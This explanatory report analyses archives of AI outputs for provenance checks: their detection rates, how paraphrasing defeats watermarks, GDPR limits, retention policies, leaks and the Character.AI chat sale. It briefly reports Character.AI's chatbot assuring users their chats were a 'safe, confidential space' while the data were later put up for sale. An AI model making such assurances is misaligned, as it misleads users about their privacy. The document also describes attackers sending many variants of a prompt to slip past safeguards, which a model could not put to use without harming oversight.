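Suppose providers that keep archives generate 70% of the AI text in question, and the rest comes from companies that do not log and from open-weight models on people's own machines. Suppose also that searches match 80% of the archived text, about the rate Krishna and colleagues found for heavily paraphrased Wikipedia text in their largest store. These two factors alone would limit detection to 56% of the AI text.

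The share still retained depends on how soon people check. The table is based on the assumption that teachers check essays within three weeks, a shopping site checks reviews spread evenly in age up to a year, and lawyers in disputes check texts spread evenly in age up to three years.

| Who checks | Caught with 30-day retention | Caught with one-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 56% | 56% |
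| Shopping site | 5% | 56% |
| Lawyers in disputes | 2% | 19% |

Teachers gain nothing from the longer period if students submit their work within 30 days of the model producing it. The shopping site gains a lot. Lawyers do badly even with a year of storage, although Ghosal and colleagues suggest court proceedings as a use for this kind of search. A provider that cares mainly about homework could therefore delete each output after 30 days and lose almost none of the benefit.

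If the match rate in a very large store were 50% instead of 80%, the ceiling would fall from 56% to 35%. For unaltered text, the ceiling rises towards 70%, because the match rate is close to 100%. Letting users opt out of logging lowers the ceiling, because the outputs they exclude count as ones the provider no longer holds.

### What the archive adds to a watermark

For a provider that already watermarks its text, an archive adds only the items it finds that the watermark misses. For unaltered text, that number depends on how strong the watermark is. The experimental watermark in the 2023 tests caught almost every unaltered 300-token passage, which leaves almost nothing for an archive to add. By OpenAI's published rates, its own text watermark misses between three and nearly six items in ten, depending on the language. Some of those will be short texts, on which an archive search is also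 unreliable.

The archive has a clearer advantage with paraphrased text. *Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested several text watermarks by having ChatGPT paraphrase 100 passages for each one, all of which the detector had caught. One paraphrase brought every watermark's detection rate below 30%, and after a few more, even the more resistant watermarks fell below 15%.

Suppose students get 100 essays from a provider with both a watermark and an archive. They hand in half unaltered and have another chatbot rewrite the other half once. If the watermark catches 60% of unaltered essays, and rewriting leaves it detectable in 30% of the essays it would otherwise have caught, it finds 30 unaltered essays and 9 rewritten ones. An archive search that catches all the unaltered essays and 80% of the rewritten ones finds 90. The archive therefore adds about 51 essays, of which 20 are unaltered. If it catches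 only 50% of the rewritten essays, it still adds about 36.

Those gains assume that the threshold still gives a 1% false positive rate in an archive of billions of outputs, which is the least certain part of the calculation. With a watermark, the formula for z gives the chance of a false positive from the length of the text alone, so a provider can set its cut-off in advance, and the risk does not rise as the system produces more text. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that an archive search has no comparable guarantee. Using both methods also combines their errors. If each wrongly flags 1% of human essays and the school acts on either result, it could accuse up to 2% of honest students.

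A provider can reduce this problem by weighing the two results together. He and colleagues combine a detector's score with the archive's similarity score:

final score = detector score / (1 + 10^(−a) − similarity)^(1/b)

Here a and b are settings that control how much the archive affects the detector's score. With both set to 1, a perfect match multiplies the score by 10, and a similarity of 0.5 multiplies it by about 1.7. With no similarity, the score stays almost the same. A weak watermark signal and a close match can thus support each other, but a moderate resemblance to something in the archive is not enough for an accusation.

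Their system also doesn't need the provider's archive. It starts with a small or empty store and adds texts that the detector flags as it works through a sequence, such as the answers under a forum question. The shopping site could do the same with its 400 reviews. If the detector caught one AI-written review, the store would then help catch reworded copies of it, and no chatbot company would have to record its users' conversations.

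### Reverse search in use

The clearest deployed example is OpenAI's Sora 2 video generator. When it launched in 2025, OpenAI said it kept internal reverse image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora with high accuracy. Such a search compares frames or sound from a suspect video with what the system has generated. This helps when someone has recorded a video from a screen, because the recording loses the signed metadata but keeps most of the picture and soundtrack.

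OpenAI's announcement included no detection rate, false positive rate or retention period, so it provides no numbers for the formula. The tools were also internal, so a reporter with a suspicious clip could not use them. OpenAI's public checking tool does not show whether the internal search still runs.

This kind of search works better for images and video than for essays, because cropping or compressing a clip leaves most of the picture in place, whereas a paraphrase can replace most of the words. Singhi and colleagues pair their image registry with a classifier that examines any image without a match, to cover images from generators outside the registry.

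## Whether data protection law permits the archive

An archive that can catch rewritten essays has to hold text written for millions of people, which brings it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR has no rule about AI archives, but it allows a company to handle personal data only on one of six legal grounds and requires it to limit what it collects, why it uses the data and how long it keeps them. A provider could probably defend keeping longer outputs for about a month if users can object. Keeping them for a year would be much harder to defend, and medical and other sensitive details are a problem however short the period.

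### When an output is personal data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on common guidance, explains in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A dismissal letter relates to the employee through its content. An essay on the causes of the First World War is about nobody alive, but a provider that stores it so that a teacher can check whether a student cheated is storing it partly to evaluate that student. In *Nowak* (2017) the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers are the candidate's personal data. An essay written by ChatGPT shows little of what a student knows, but her use of ChatGPT to get it is still information about her.

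The person must also be identifiable by means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. Even without an account field, an entry remains personal data for a provider that keeps chat histories linking it to the user.

Removing the user's identity doesn't anonymise the other people mentioned in the text. The European Commission plans to make Google share search data with rival search engines, and Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, wrote to the Commission that anonymising the people who search leaves the GDPR fully applicable to everyone else in the data. Talus stresses that the letter's comments are specific to that case, but this point follows from the definition of personal data, so it should hold equally for a patient named in a chatbot's summary.

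Under the EDPB draft, a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data falls under the GDPR as a whole unless the company handles the two parts separately. Sorting 90 billion entries with a program that sometimes misses a name would not achieve that separation, so a provider has to assume that the GDPR covers its whole archive, even if most of it is recipes and computer code.

### Which legal ground could support it

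Three of the six legal grounds for processing personal data might justify the archive. A fourth, performance of a contract, covers the chat history that a user wants to reread, but not a copy kept for teachers to search, because the user does not need that copy.

#### Legal obligation

A provider could argue that it must log outputs to comply with the AI Act. Article 50(2) requires robust technical solutions, and OpenAI's text watermark misses many unaltered passages. The EU Code of Practice says logging can help meet the Act's quality requirements.

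A company cannot justify the archive as a legal obligation, because logging is one of the Code's optional measures, which, according to the European Commission text, "are not legally required and are purely voluntary". Article 50(2) of the AI Act itself requires robustness only as far as is technically feasible. In 2014 the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, advised that the legal obligation ground applies only where a company has no choice about complying, and that voluntary commitments do not count.

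The duty to log "where necessary" in the Code's first draft would not have changed this, because the Code is voluntary and Article 6(3) of the GDPR requires the obligation to come from EU or national law. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) adds that Article 50 applies alongside data protection law and does not replace it.

#### Consent

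Consent has to be freely given, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. A novelist who wants to show later which passages a chatbot drafted might well agree to an archive, but a student who plans to hand in an essay written by ChatGPT will refuse, or agree and then withdraw consent. Neither can consent for the people named in their texts.

#### Legitimate interests

The remaining legal ground is legitimate interests, which private companies use most when no law or contract requires the processing. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) sets out its three conditions. The company or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people whose data is processed must not outweigh it.

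The first condition, a legitimate interest, is easy to meet, because the interests of third parties count and a school has an obvious interest in honest coursework. Necessity is harder, because the provider has to show that a less intrusive method, such as its watermark, would not be enough. The legal case therefore depends on how much detection the archive adds to the watermark. That figure differs between providers, and none has published it.

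The balance depends largely on what users can reasonably expect. People who ask a chatbot about a divorce do not expect strangers to be able to check guesses about its answer against the archive. Clear notice, results limited to yes or no, restricted access and an easy way to object would all count in the provider's favour.

The closest ruling concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that copied records of people's release from their debts out of a public insolvency register. The register deleted the records after six months, but SCHUFA kept them for three years in case a lender asked. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA could not keep them longer than the register did. SCHUFA had followed an industry code of conduct approved by a regulator, but the Court held that such a code cannot permit processing that fails the balancing of interests. A provider that logs outputs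 under the EU Code would have no better defence on that point. Its archive would also resemble SCHUFA's, since it would store everybody's data in case outsiders later asked about a few people.

### Sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's health, religion, political opinions or sex life unless one of the article's own exemptions applies, and legitimate interests are not among them. An archive of chatbot outputs will contain such data, for example in letters to oncologists and drafts of asylum statements. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must treat a whole dataset as sensitive when it cannot process the sensitive parts separately from the rest.

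None of the exemptions that allow the processing of sensitive personal data fits a general archive. Explicit consent has to come from the person the data describe, who is often not the user. The exemption for legal claims covers actual disputes, and the one for substantial public interest applies only where a law provides for it. Providers already face this problem with ordinary chat histories, but they can say that the user gave them that information to get an answer, whereas an archive uses it for something the user did not request.

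A provider could filter out sensitive outputs before storing anything. The filter would miss some, and it would also discard harmless text, because a program that looks for medical language will have difficulty distinguishing a patient's letter from a nursing student's essay on diabetes. Coursework in medicine, theology and politics would then be the easiest to fake, because the archive would be missing more of the AI text on those subjects.

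The EU may loosen this rule. A package of amendments called the digital omnibus would allow some processing of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems. Member states have added safeguards to that exemption, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), but the amendment is not yet law. A provider might argue that checking outputs is part of operating its system, though a log kept for teachers is much less closely related to running a chatbot than a log kept to correct its errors.

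### Purpose, quantity and time

Krishna and colleagues treat the conversations that providers already hold for abuse monitoring as an archive. Under the GDPR, a company may reuse data only for a purpose compatible with the original one, unless people consent or a specific law allows it. A 2022 case concerned the Hungarian internet provider Digi, which had copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault and left them there for well over a year, until an ethical hacker got in. The EU Court of Justice accepted that fixing faults was closely enough linked to serving those customers, but ruled that Digi could not keep the copy once the tests were over.

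The link is weaker for provenance checks, because outsiders would use the data, sometimes against the user. A provider can avoid the compatibility question for new outputs by announcing the purpose before it collects them, but not for outputs it already has.

Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose needs. An archive for provenance checks does not need prompts, account names or very short outputs. A provider that stores short outputs keeps private material that its search can barely use. The web-scraping guidelines recommend similar limits for training data, such as precise criteria for what to collect and filters that exclude whole categories.

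The storage limitation principle applies the same reasoning to time. By the earlier estimates, checking homework justifies keeping outputs for about a month, and only the shopping site and the lawyers benefit from a year. It is hard to argue that everyone's outputs must be kept that long for those two uses. A provider could keep product reviews longer than other text if it can recognise them.

Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a system's design and, by default, to process only the data the purpose needs. A long retention period is difficult to reconcile with that default, even if users can shorten it through the control that the EU Code promises. Article 25 also makes a readable archive hard to justify where a fingerprint finds copies as reliably as a stored original, as it may for images.

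#### The impact assessment

A provider would have to write a data protection impact assessment before starting the archive, because Article 35 requires one for large-scale processing of sensitive data. The assessment must describe the processing, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and remedies. If a high risk remains, the provider must consult its regulator before processing begins. An honest assessment would need the rate at which a real archive wrongly matches human essays, which is the missing figure discussed in the previous section. The legal duty could therefore produce evidence that researchers have been unable to obtain.

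The assessment would also have to consider Article 22, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect someone. In a second SCHUFA case, decided on the same day as the first, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. A provider that tells schools its system wrote a text could likewise be making such a decision if schools routinely punish students based on the answer. Krishna and colleagues recommend answering only yes or no to protect privacy, but this makes that outcome more likely because the teacher has nothing else to weigh, such as the length of the match or the date of the stored text.

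### Whether detection can override a deletion request

A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT could then ask OpenAI to erase it. Krishna and colleagues recognise that this would let cheats remove their essays from the archive, and believe that detection justifies temporarily overriding such requests. They rely on three exceptions in Article 17(3) of the GDPR: freedom of expression and information, legal claims and, possibly in future, a legal obligation. They cite OpenAI's practice of keeping deleted chats for 30 days as a precedent.

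Exceptions to the right to erasure matter only once that right arises, and it arises only in certain situations, for instance when the data are no longer necessary or when the user withdraws consent. If the archive rests on legitimate interests, the user has to object on grounds relating to her own situation. The provider may then continue only if it shows compelling reasons that override hers. A user who wants to escape detection has weak grounds, and the provider might be able to refuse erasure without relying on any exception, whereas a woman who asked about an abortion has very strong grounds. The provider can't tell these two users apart without reading what they wrote, which is a good reason to grant all such requests.

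While the provider decides, the user can require it to restrict the data under Article 18. The provider may then store the entry but, with narrow exceptions, may not use it, so a teacher's search would have to skip it. The GDPR's temporary measure therefore does the opposite of the one Krishna and colleagues propose.

The exceptions are narrower than the researchers suggest. The first covers processing necessary for exercising freedom of expression and information. Voters have a strong interest in knowing whether a politician's recorded confession is synthetic, so a provider could reasonably refuse to erase that clip. But most outputs are never published, and the public has no comparable interest in a private letter.

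The exception for legal claims suits a dispute that exists or is clearly coming. If someone sues over a libellous text, the provider can keep the relevant entries. Krishna and colleagues have in mind a complete archive, kept in case anyone ever sues. In its 2018 guidance on sending data abroad, the EDPB said that the "mere possibility" of future proceedings is not enough to satisfy the same phrase. That guidance concerned transfers, but there is no obvious reason to read identical words more generously for deletion.

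The third exception does not apply because no EU law obliges a provider to log outputs. That reasoning would not cover a court order to preserve data. OpenAI's 30-day retention is one company's practice for monitoring abuse, a purpose more closely linked to running the service than proving where content came from.

The dispute over the override matters mainly for archives that last longer than a month, which are also the hardest to justify on other grounds. Article 12 requires a company to act on a request without undue delay, but gives it up to one month to tell the person what it has done. Most entries in a one-month archive would expire at about that deadline.

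Deletion may also be difficult in practice, because a provider whose archive has no account field may be unable to find a user's entries. Article 11 then excuses the provider from searching unless the user supplies information that identifies the entries. She could supply the text, which the provenance search would find, but the employee named in a dismissal letter has no copy to submit.

One partial remedy is to remove personal information when the person asks. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, proposed this for signed provenance records in its comments on the second draft of the EU Code, with the technical information about the tools left intact. It also argued that relying on the GDPR alone was not enough, because what counts as personal data in such records is "genuinely contested". The proposal concerned metadata, but a provider could similarly delete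 the employee's name from an archived letter and keep the rest. A 300-word text would usually still match without the name, though the remaining details might identify her anyway.

### What the rulings on data retention add

The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws that make telecoms companies store records about everyone. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down an EU directive that required them to keep data on who contacted whom, when and from where for between six months and two years. The directive covered even people with no direct or indirect connection to serious crime. *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) applied the same reasoning to national laws. Germany's law set much shorter periods, four weeks for location data and ten weeks for other connection data, but the Court rejected it in *SpaceNet* (2022) because even a few weeks of such records can reveal a great deal about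 a person's private life.

These rulings apply EU rules for communications services to laws that compel storage for the police, so they do not bind a company that chooses to set up an archive. A conversation with a chatbot is probably not a communication under those rules, since there is no second person. Users who can turn logging off are also in a better position than telephone customers, who could not opt out of storage under the retention laws.

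The reasoning still bears on the balance of interests, because the same fundamental rights to privacy and data protection apply there. In one respect an output archive is worse than anything in those cases, because it stores content. In *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court found that the directive did not destroy the essence of the right to privacy, partly because companies were not storing the content of communications.

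A law requiring every provider to archive its outputs would therefore conflict directly with this case law. The Court has allowed general retention of traffic data only for a limited time and to counter a serious and present threat to national security, and catching plagiarism would fall far short of that standard.

The EU Court of Justice has been more lenient about IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. In April 2024 it allowed France to have everyone's IP addresses stored, even to pursue online copyright infringement, provided that a watertight separation from other data prevents anyone from drawing precise conclusions about people's lives. This ruling is the best support in the case law for an index that holds only fingerprints and is kept separate from chat histories. A provider whose engineers could easily join the two databases could not rely on it.

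### The legal status of fingerprints

If a fingerprint index were anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to it and most of the difficulties above would disappear. The leading judgment is *EDPS v SRB*, from September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive their data.

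The Court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, because it depends on whether the recipient can realistically identify the person. But the SRB held the key, and its duty to inform people depended on its own position when it collected the comments. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the Court's approach "relative", meaning that the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another.

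This changes little for the provider. As long as it keeps chat histories, it can compute the fingerprint of every saved answer and match the results against the index to find the user. The index is then personal data for the provider, even if the codes look scrambled. An outside organisation that holds only the index could be in Deloitte's position. The table applies the EDPB draft to four possible holders of the index.

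| Who holds the fingerprints | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A provider that also keeps chat histories | Personal data |
| A provider that has deleted every other copy | Depends on whether anyone could realistically guess or reconstruct the texts |
| A contractor that runs the search on the provider's behalf | Personal data, because the provider's position decides |
| An independent body with purposes of its own | Possibly anonymous, unless it could pass the index to somebody able to identify people |

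In the fourth case, under *EDPS v SRB*, the provider would still have to tell its users, when it collects the data, that it intends to pass fingerprints to this body.

The second case is the most interesting because a provider might delete everything else to escape the GDPR. The draft applies three tests: whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something meaningful about a particular person. Failing one test leads to further analysis rather than settling the matter. The third test is difficult for a fingerprint index. In one of the draft's examples, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset, works out that Alex's data went into it, and so learns that Alex belongs to a rowing club. A provenance check likewise lets anyone who guesses the wording of a colleague's complaint find out whether it is in the index. A fingerprint that tolerates rewording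 is vulnerable to such guesses, unlike an exact hash of a long text.

The draft also widens the group of people whose abilities count, naming rogue employees, police, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals. A company may normally assume that others obey the law, but not if there is evidence that they don't, such as earlier break-ins at comparable companies. An AI provider's history of leaks therefore affects the legal status of its index.

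Encryption helps only while nobody with access could realistically decrypt the data. Singhi and colleagues' split key seems to meet that condition, but their optional store of encrypted images undermines it, because the keyholders can decrypt the images together. Under the draft, a person can be identifiable even when the means of identification are spread across several organisations, if those organisations are reasonably likely to combine them, and an agreed procedure for doing so makes that likely.

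Fingerprints still help the provider under the GDPR. They count in its favour when a regulator weighs legitimate interests, and they help it meet the requirement for data protection by design. If someone steals properly encrypted data, Article 34 may also exempt the provider from notifying every person affected.

#### The digital omnibus

The consultation on the anonymisation draft closed on 30 October 2026, and the definition that the draft interprets has also been under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a holder-by-holder test into the GDPR. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a critical commentary, reported that the member states' compromise text of May 2026 had deleted that test. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states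 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymised data, in which a company has replaced the link to a person with a code. Negotiations on the final law had to wait for the European Parliament to settle its position.

Even the Commission's version would have been little help to a provider that keeps its users' chats, since that provider can identify those users under any of these tests. It would mainly have helped an independent body that holds only the index.

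### China and California

Chinese law, by contrast, requires providers to keep logs in some cases. The *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. A provider can supply content without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content.

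The log the EU Code allows may hold only outputs, so it can show what a system wrote. The Chinese log must record who asked for an unlabelled file, but the rule does not expressly require a copy of the file. It would help the police trace a deepfake to a customer, but it would not help a teacher check whether a paragraph came from a chatbot.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services forbid providers from unlawfully retaining inputs and usage records that could identify a user. China's general data protection law has no equivalent of the legitimate interests ground. A Chinese provider that wanted to archive everyone's outputs voluntarily would therefore usually need consent, whereas its six-month log rests on a legal duty.

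California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after a postponement. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free public tool that shows whether their system created or altered an image, a video or a sound recording. The requirement doesn't cover text. The tool may show which system made the file, but not information that could be tied to a particular user. Providers may not keep submitted content longer than they need to comply with the Act. They also generally may not collect personal information from people who use the tool, though someone who sends feedback can agree to leave contact details.

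These limits protect a reporter who has a leaked recording. They do not apply to the provider's own store of outputs, so the Act neither requires nor forbids an archive.

Both laws make a simpler lookup possible. The Chinese metadata label includes a reference number for the content, and the Californian hidden disclosure includes a unique identifier. A provider could keep a list of these identifiers and confirm a file's origin without storing the file or searching for similar ones. But if the metadata is removed, the identifier is lost too, unless the provider has also hidden it in a watermark.

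## What providers already keep, and what has leaked

Krishna and colleagues defended the output archive partly by arguing that providers store conversations anyway. In December 2026 that is still true of most chats. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let people have their chats stored for less time or, under some business contracts, not at all. An archive would have to override those choices or miss the students who make them.

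### What the companies keep

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) cover consumers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) give the different terms for businesses that connect their own software to a model through an API (a programming interface). Some of these businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider stores neither their prompts nor the answers. Google's notice covers only its Gemini apps, so the table has no API entries for Google.

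| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | No fixed limit; the user can delete them at any time | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to three years if a human reviewer has read them |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business accounts | 72 hours |
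| API traffic | 30 days | Up to 30 days | – |
| Zero-retention contracts | Never logged | Not stored, except for the most powerful models | – |
| Longer storage | For security or legal reasons | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules; up to five for de-identified copies if the user allows training | Up to three years for feedback and the chats attached to it |

All three companies keep data longer than these periods if the law requires it, and in 2025 a US court made OpenAI keep deleted chats for months. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation doesn't delete files the user saved separately, so a finished essay can remain after the chat that produced it is gone. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them, but that doesn't remove names from the text.

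Smaller services may keep more. Character.AI, where people role-play with invented characters for weeks or months, stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required even customers with zero-retention contracts to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use the company's Mythos-class models. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be seen only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt hoping one will get past the safeguards.

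Supporters of an archive can point out that even these customers' prompts and answers are now stored for a month. Opponents can cite the same policy as proof that one good reason to store data is enough to narrow an exemption, since customers whose contracts ruled out storage in May had to accept it in June to get the new models.

### What an archive would add

A 30-day archive adds little risk for a saved chat, because the provider already keeps the same text for longer, together with the prompts and the user's name. The added risk comes from storing a second copy in a separate system, with its own staff and possible mistakes.

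The difference is larger for people who try to leave no record. A 30-day archive would keep a temporary Gemini chat ten times as long as it is kept now, and would store OpenAI's zero-retention traffic for the first time. It would change almost nothing for somebody who deletes a ChatGPT conversation at once, because OpenAI may already take 30 days to remove it. A one-year archive would keep that conversation about twelve times as long.

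Suppose a provider generates three billion answers a day, a tenth of them in temporary chats or chats that users delete at once. If it removes those answers after 30 days, it holds about 9 billion of them at any time. A one-year archive would hold about 110 billion. The extra 100 billion would all be answers that users had chosen not to keep, and people probably make that choice most often when the subject is private.

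An archive also needs a search index. Chat histories are organised by account, so finding every conversation about abortion means scanning all of them, whereas an embedding index would return those conversations in seconds. A thief who had copied the raw text could build such an index, so an existing one would only save the thief some computing time. It would help a dishonest employee more if that employee could run searches but couldn't copy the whole store. The embeddings also need protection, since researchers have recovered much of the original wording from text embeddings.

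The largest change from current logging would be letting outsiders search the stored data. Anthropic's safeguards for its 30-day store show what a provider can do when nobody outside needs the data. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. A provenance service would instead run searches for thousands of teachers and editors every day. Some of them would lose their passwords, and even accurate answers to well-chosen queries can reveal what the store contains.

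In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), Ryan Kriger, a former lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, said of AI companies, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." The article also gives the usual reply, that storage can benefit users who want a chatbot to remember earlier conversations. This applies to chat histories, but an archive for provenance checks is of little use to most of the people whose text is in it.

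### Databases left open

Several companies have exposed stored AI conversations by failing to put a password on a database. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anybody on the internet could query a database belonging to DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot developer. It held more than a million log entries, including readable chat histories and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz contacted the company.

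Two months later the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported an open database at GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. It contained about 93,000 images and text files (47.8 gigabytes), including some users' prompts. Many of the images were sexual, and some appeared to depict children.

A much larger exposure followed in October 2026 at 302.ai, an aggregator that gives customers access to many companies' models through one service. Cybernews researchers found an open storage bucket, a type of online file store. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The files also included business documents, according to *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić,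 2026) gave a slightly higher count. Cybernews did not confirm any misuse of the data.

The files averaged about 1.3 megabytes, far more than a text conversation needs, so most of the volume was probably images, video and documents. By the earlier estimate, 30 days of outputs from one of the largest providers would fill 225 terabytes, about ten times the 302.ai leak. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy all of it in about two days, and could copy just the outputs on one subject or in one language much faster.

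The 302.ai case also shows a limit of the retention policies in the table. Even if a model's developer deletes its copy of a conversation after 30 days, or never makes one, the aggregator that passed on the request can keep its own.

This kind of mistake is common. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints, the network addresses where AI systems accept requests, exposed on the open internet. Only 2% of them required a login. An exposed endpoint doesn't necessarily give access to stored chats, so the figure is better evidence of the industry's security habits than of how many chat archives are exposed.

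OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear among the owners of these open databases. Their larger security teams are some reason to expect their archives to be safer than DeepSeek's logs, but those archives would also be far more attractive targets.

### Leaks that companies had not noticed

Public cases include only the leaks that somebody discovered and reported. HD Moore, a security researcher, looked for others on behalf of the security firm Dragos. According to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), his team sent almost two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique fake secret, such as a password or the access key to an empty cloud account, so if anybody tried to use one, the team knew which service had leaked it.

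Strangers used the secrets that researchers had fed to AI. Moore found evidence that intruders had broken into three providers without the companies' knowledge. Resellers were also logging prompts, and some services ignored customers' privacy settings. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, adds that companies in inference marketplaces, where many firms compete to run the same models, had gained unauthorised access to customers' prompts.

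The test probably missed many breaches, because it relies on thieves trying the passwords they steal, and someone who copies a conversation about a divorce can read it without leaving a trace. Moore's results also don't show how likely a leak is at any particular large provider. But they do show that a company's own belief that nobody has broken in is weak evidence.

### Chats that people published by accident

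Some conversations became public through the chatbots' own sharing features rather than a break-in. In summer 2025 reporters found about 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had created a link to share a chat and ticked a box that let search engines find it, though many seem not to have understood what the box did. OpenAI withdrew the option within days. In August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pressing Grok's share button was enough to put a conversation on a public page.

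These cases are weak evidence against an archive because an archive has no share button. But they show that a company can easily misjudge what its users have agreed to, and a provider that relied on users to understand a logging setting could make the same mistake.

In March 2023, a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT let some people see the titles of other users' conversations. Deleting chats after a set period would have protected only the older titles. Encrypting the stored histories would not have helped, because the system would still have decrypted them before showing them to the wrong person.

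### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also hand over its archive on purpose. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell its business, including the chats.

Users had reason to think this would not happen. The company's privacy policy included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot produced replies describing itself as a "safe, confidential space". Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026) reports that the US Trustee's office, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, quoted such a reply in a court filing. The office found the policy "ambiguous" and asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent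 expert who advises the court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court ordered that an ombudsman review any sale.

On 14 November Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of Character.AI's debts. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

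Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reviewed the signed contract. Character.AI's assurances to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitments for the period afterwards. The deal also depended on a court order letting the chats move without further consent and freeing the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

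On 23 November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the data for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile, internet address and any risk score the company had assigned. Some users had confided in "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The buyer would not have had to honour deletion requests and could have sold the data again. The attorneys general asked the court to reject the terms and argued that any sale must leave out children's chats and other sensitive data.

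Character.AI's bankruptcy sale would transfer adults' chat histories to the buyer along with the platform. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December, the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winner with a bid of over $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The sale excludes accounts registered to under-18s and their data, though it would presumably include the data of a 15-year-old who signed up with a false age. Character.AI says that the buyer will run the service and is not a data broker, and that the transfer lets users keep their conversations. The buyer has promised to maintain the company's privacy standards. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

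A provenance archive would be an asset in the same way. Krishna and colleagues propose limits on access, but these would be the provider's own rules, and a buyer could drop them unless a court or a law required otherwise. A court could order an old archive destroyed without harming the service, because nobody needs it to keep using a chatbot. It would have more reason to let chat histories pass to a new owner, because users want to reread them.

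### Which safeguards would have helped

No known leak has come from a store kept for provenance checks, but few such stores are known to exist, so this is weak evidence that they are safe. The clearest example is OpenAI's internal search for Sora videos. The leaked data came from ordinary logs, chat histories and file stores. The table gives estimates of how much less harm each leak would have done if the company had kept its data in the ways proposed for a provenance archive.

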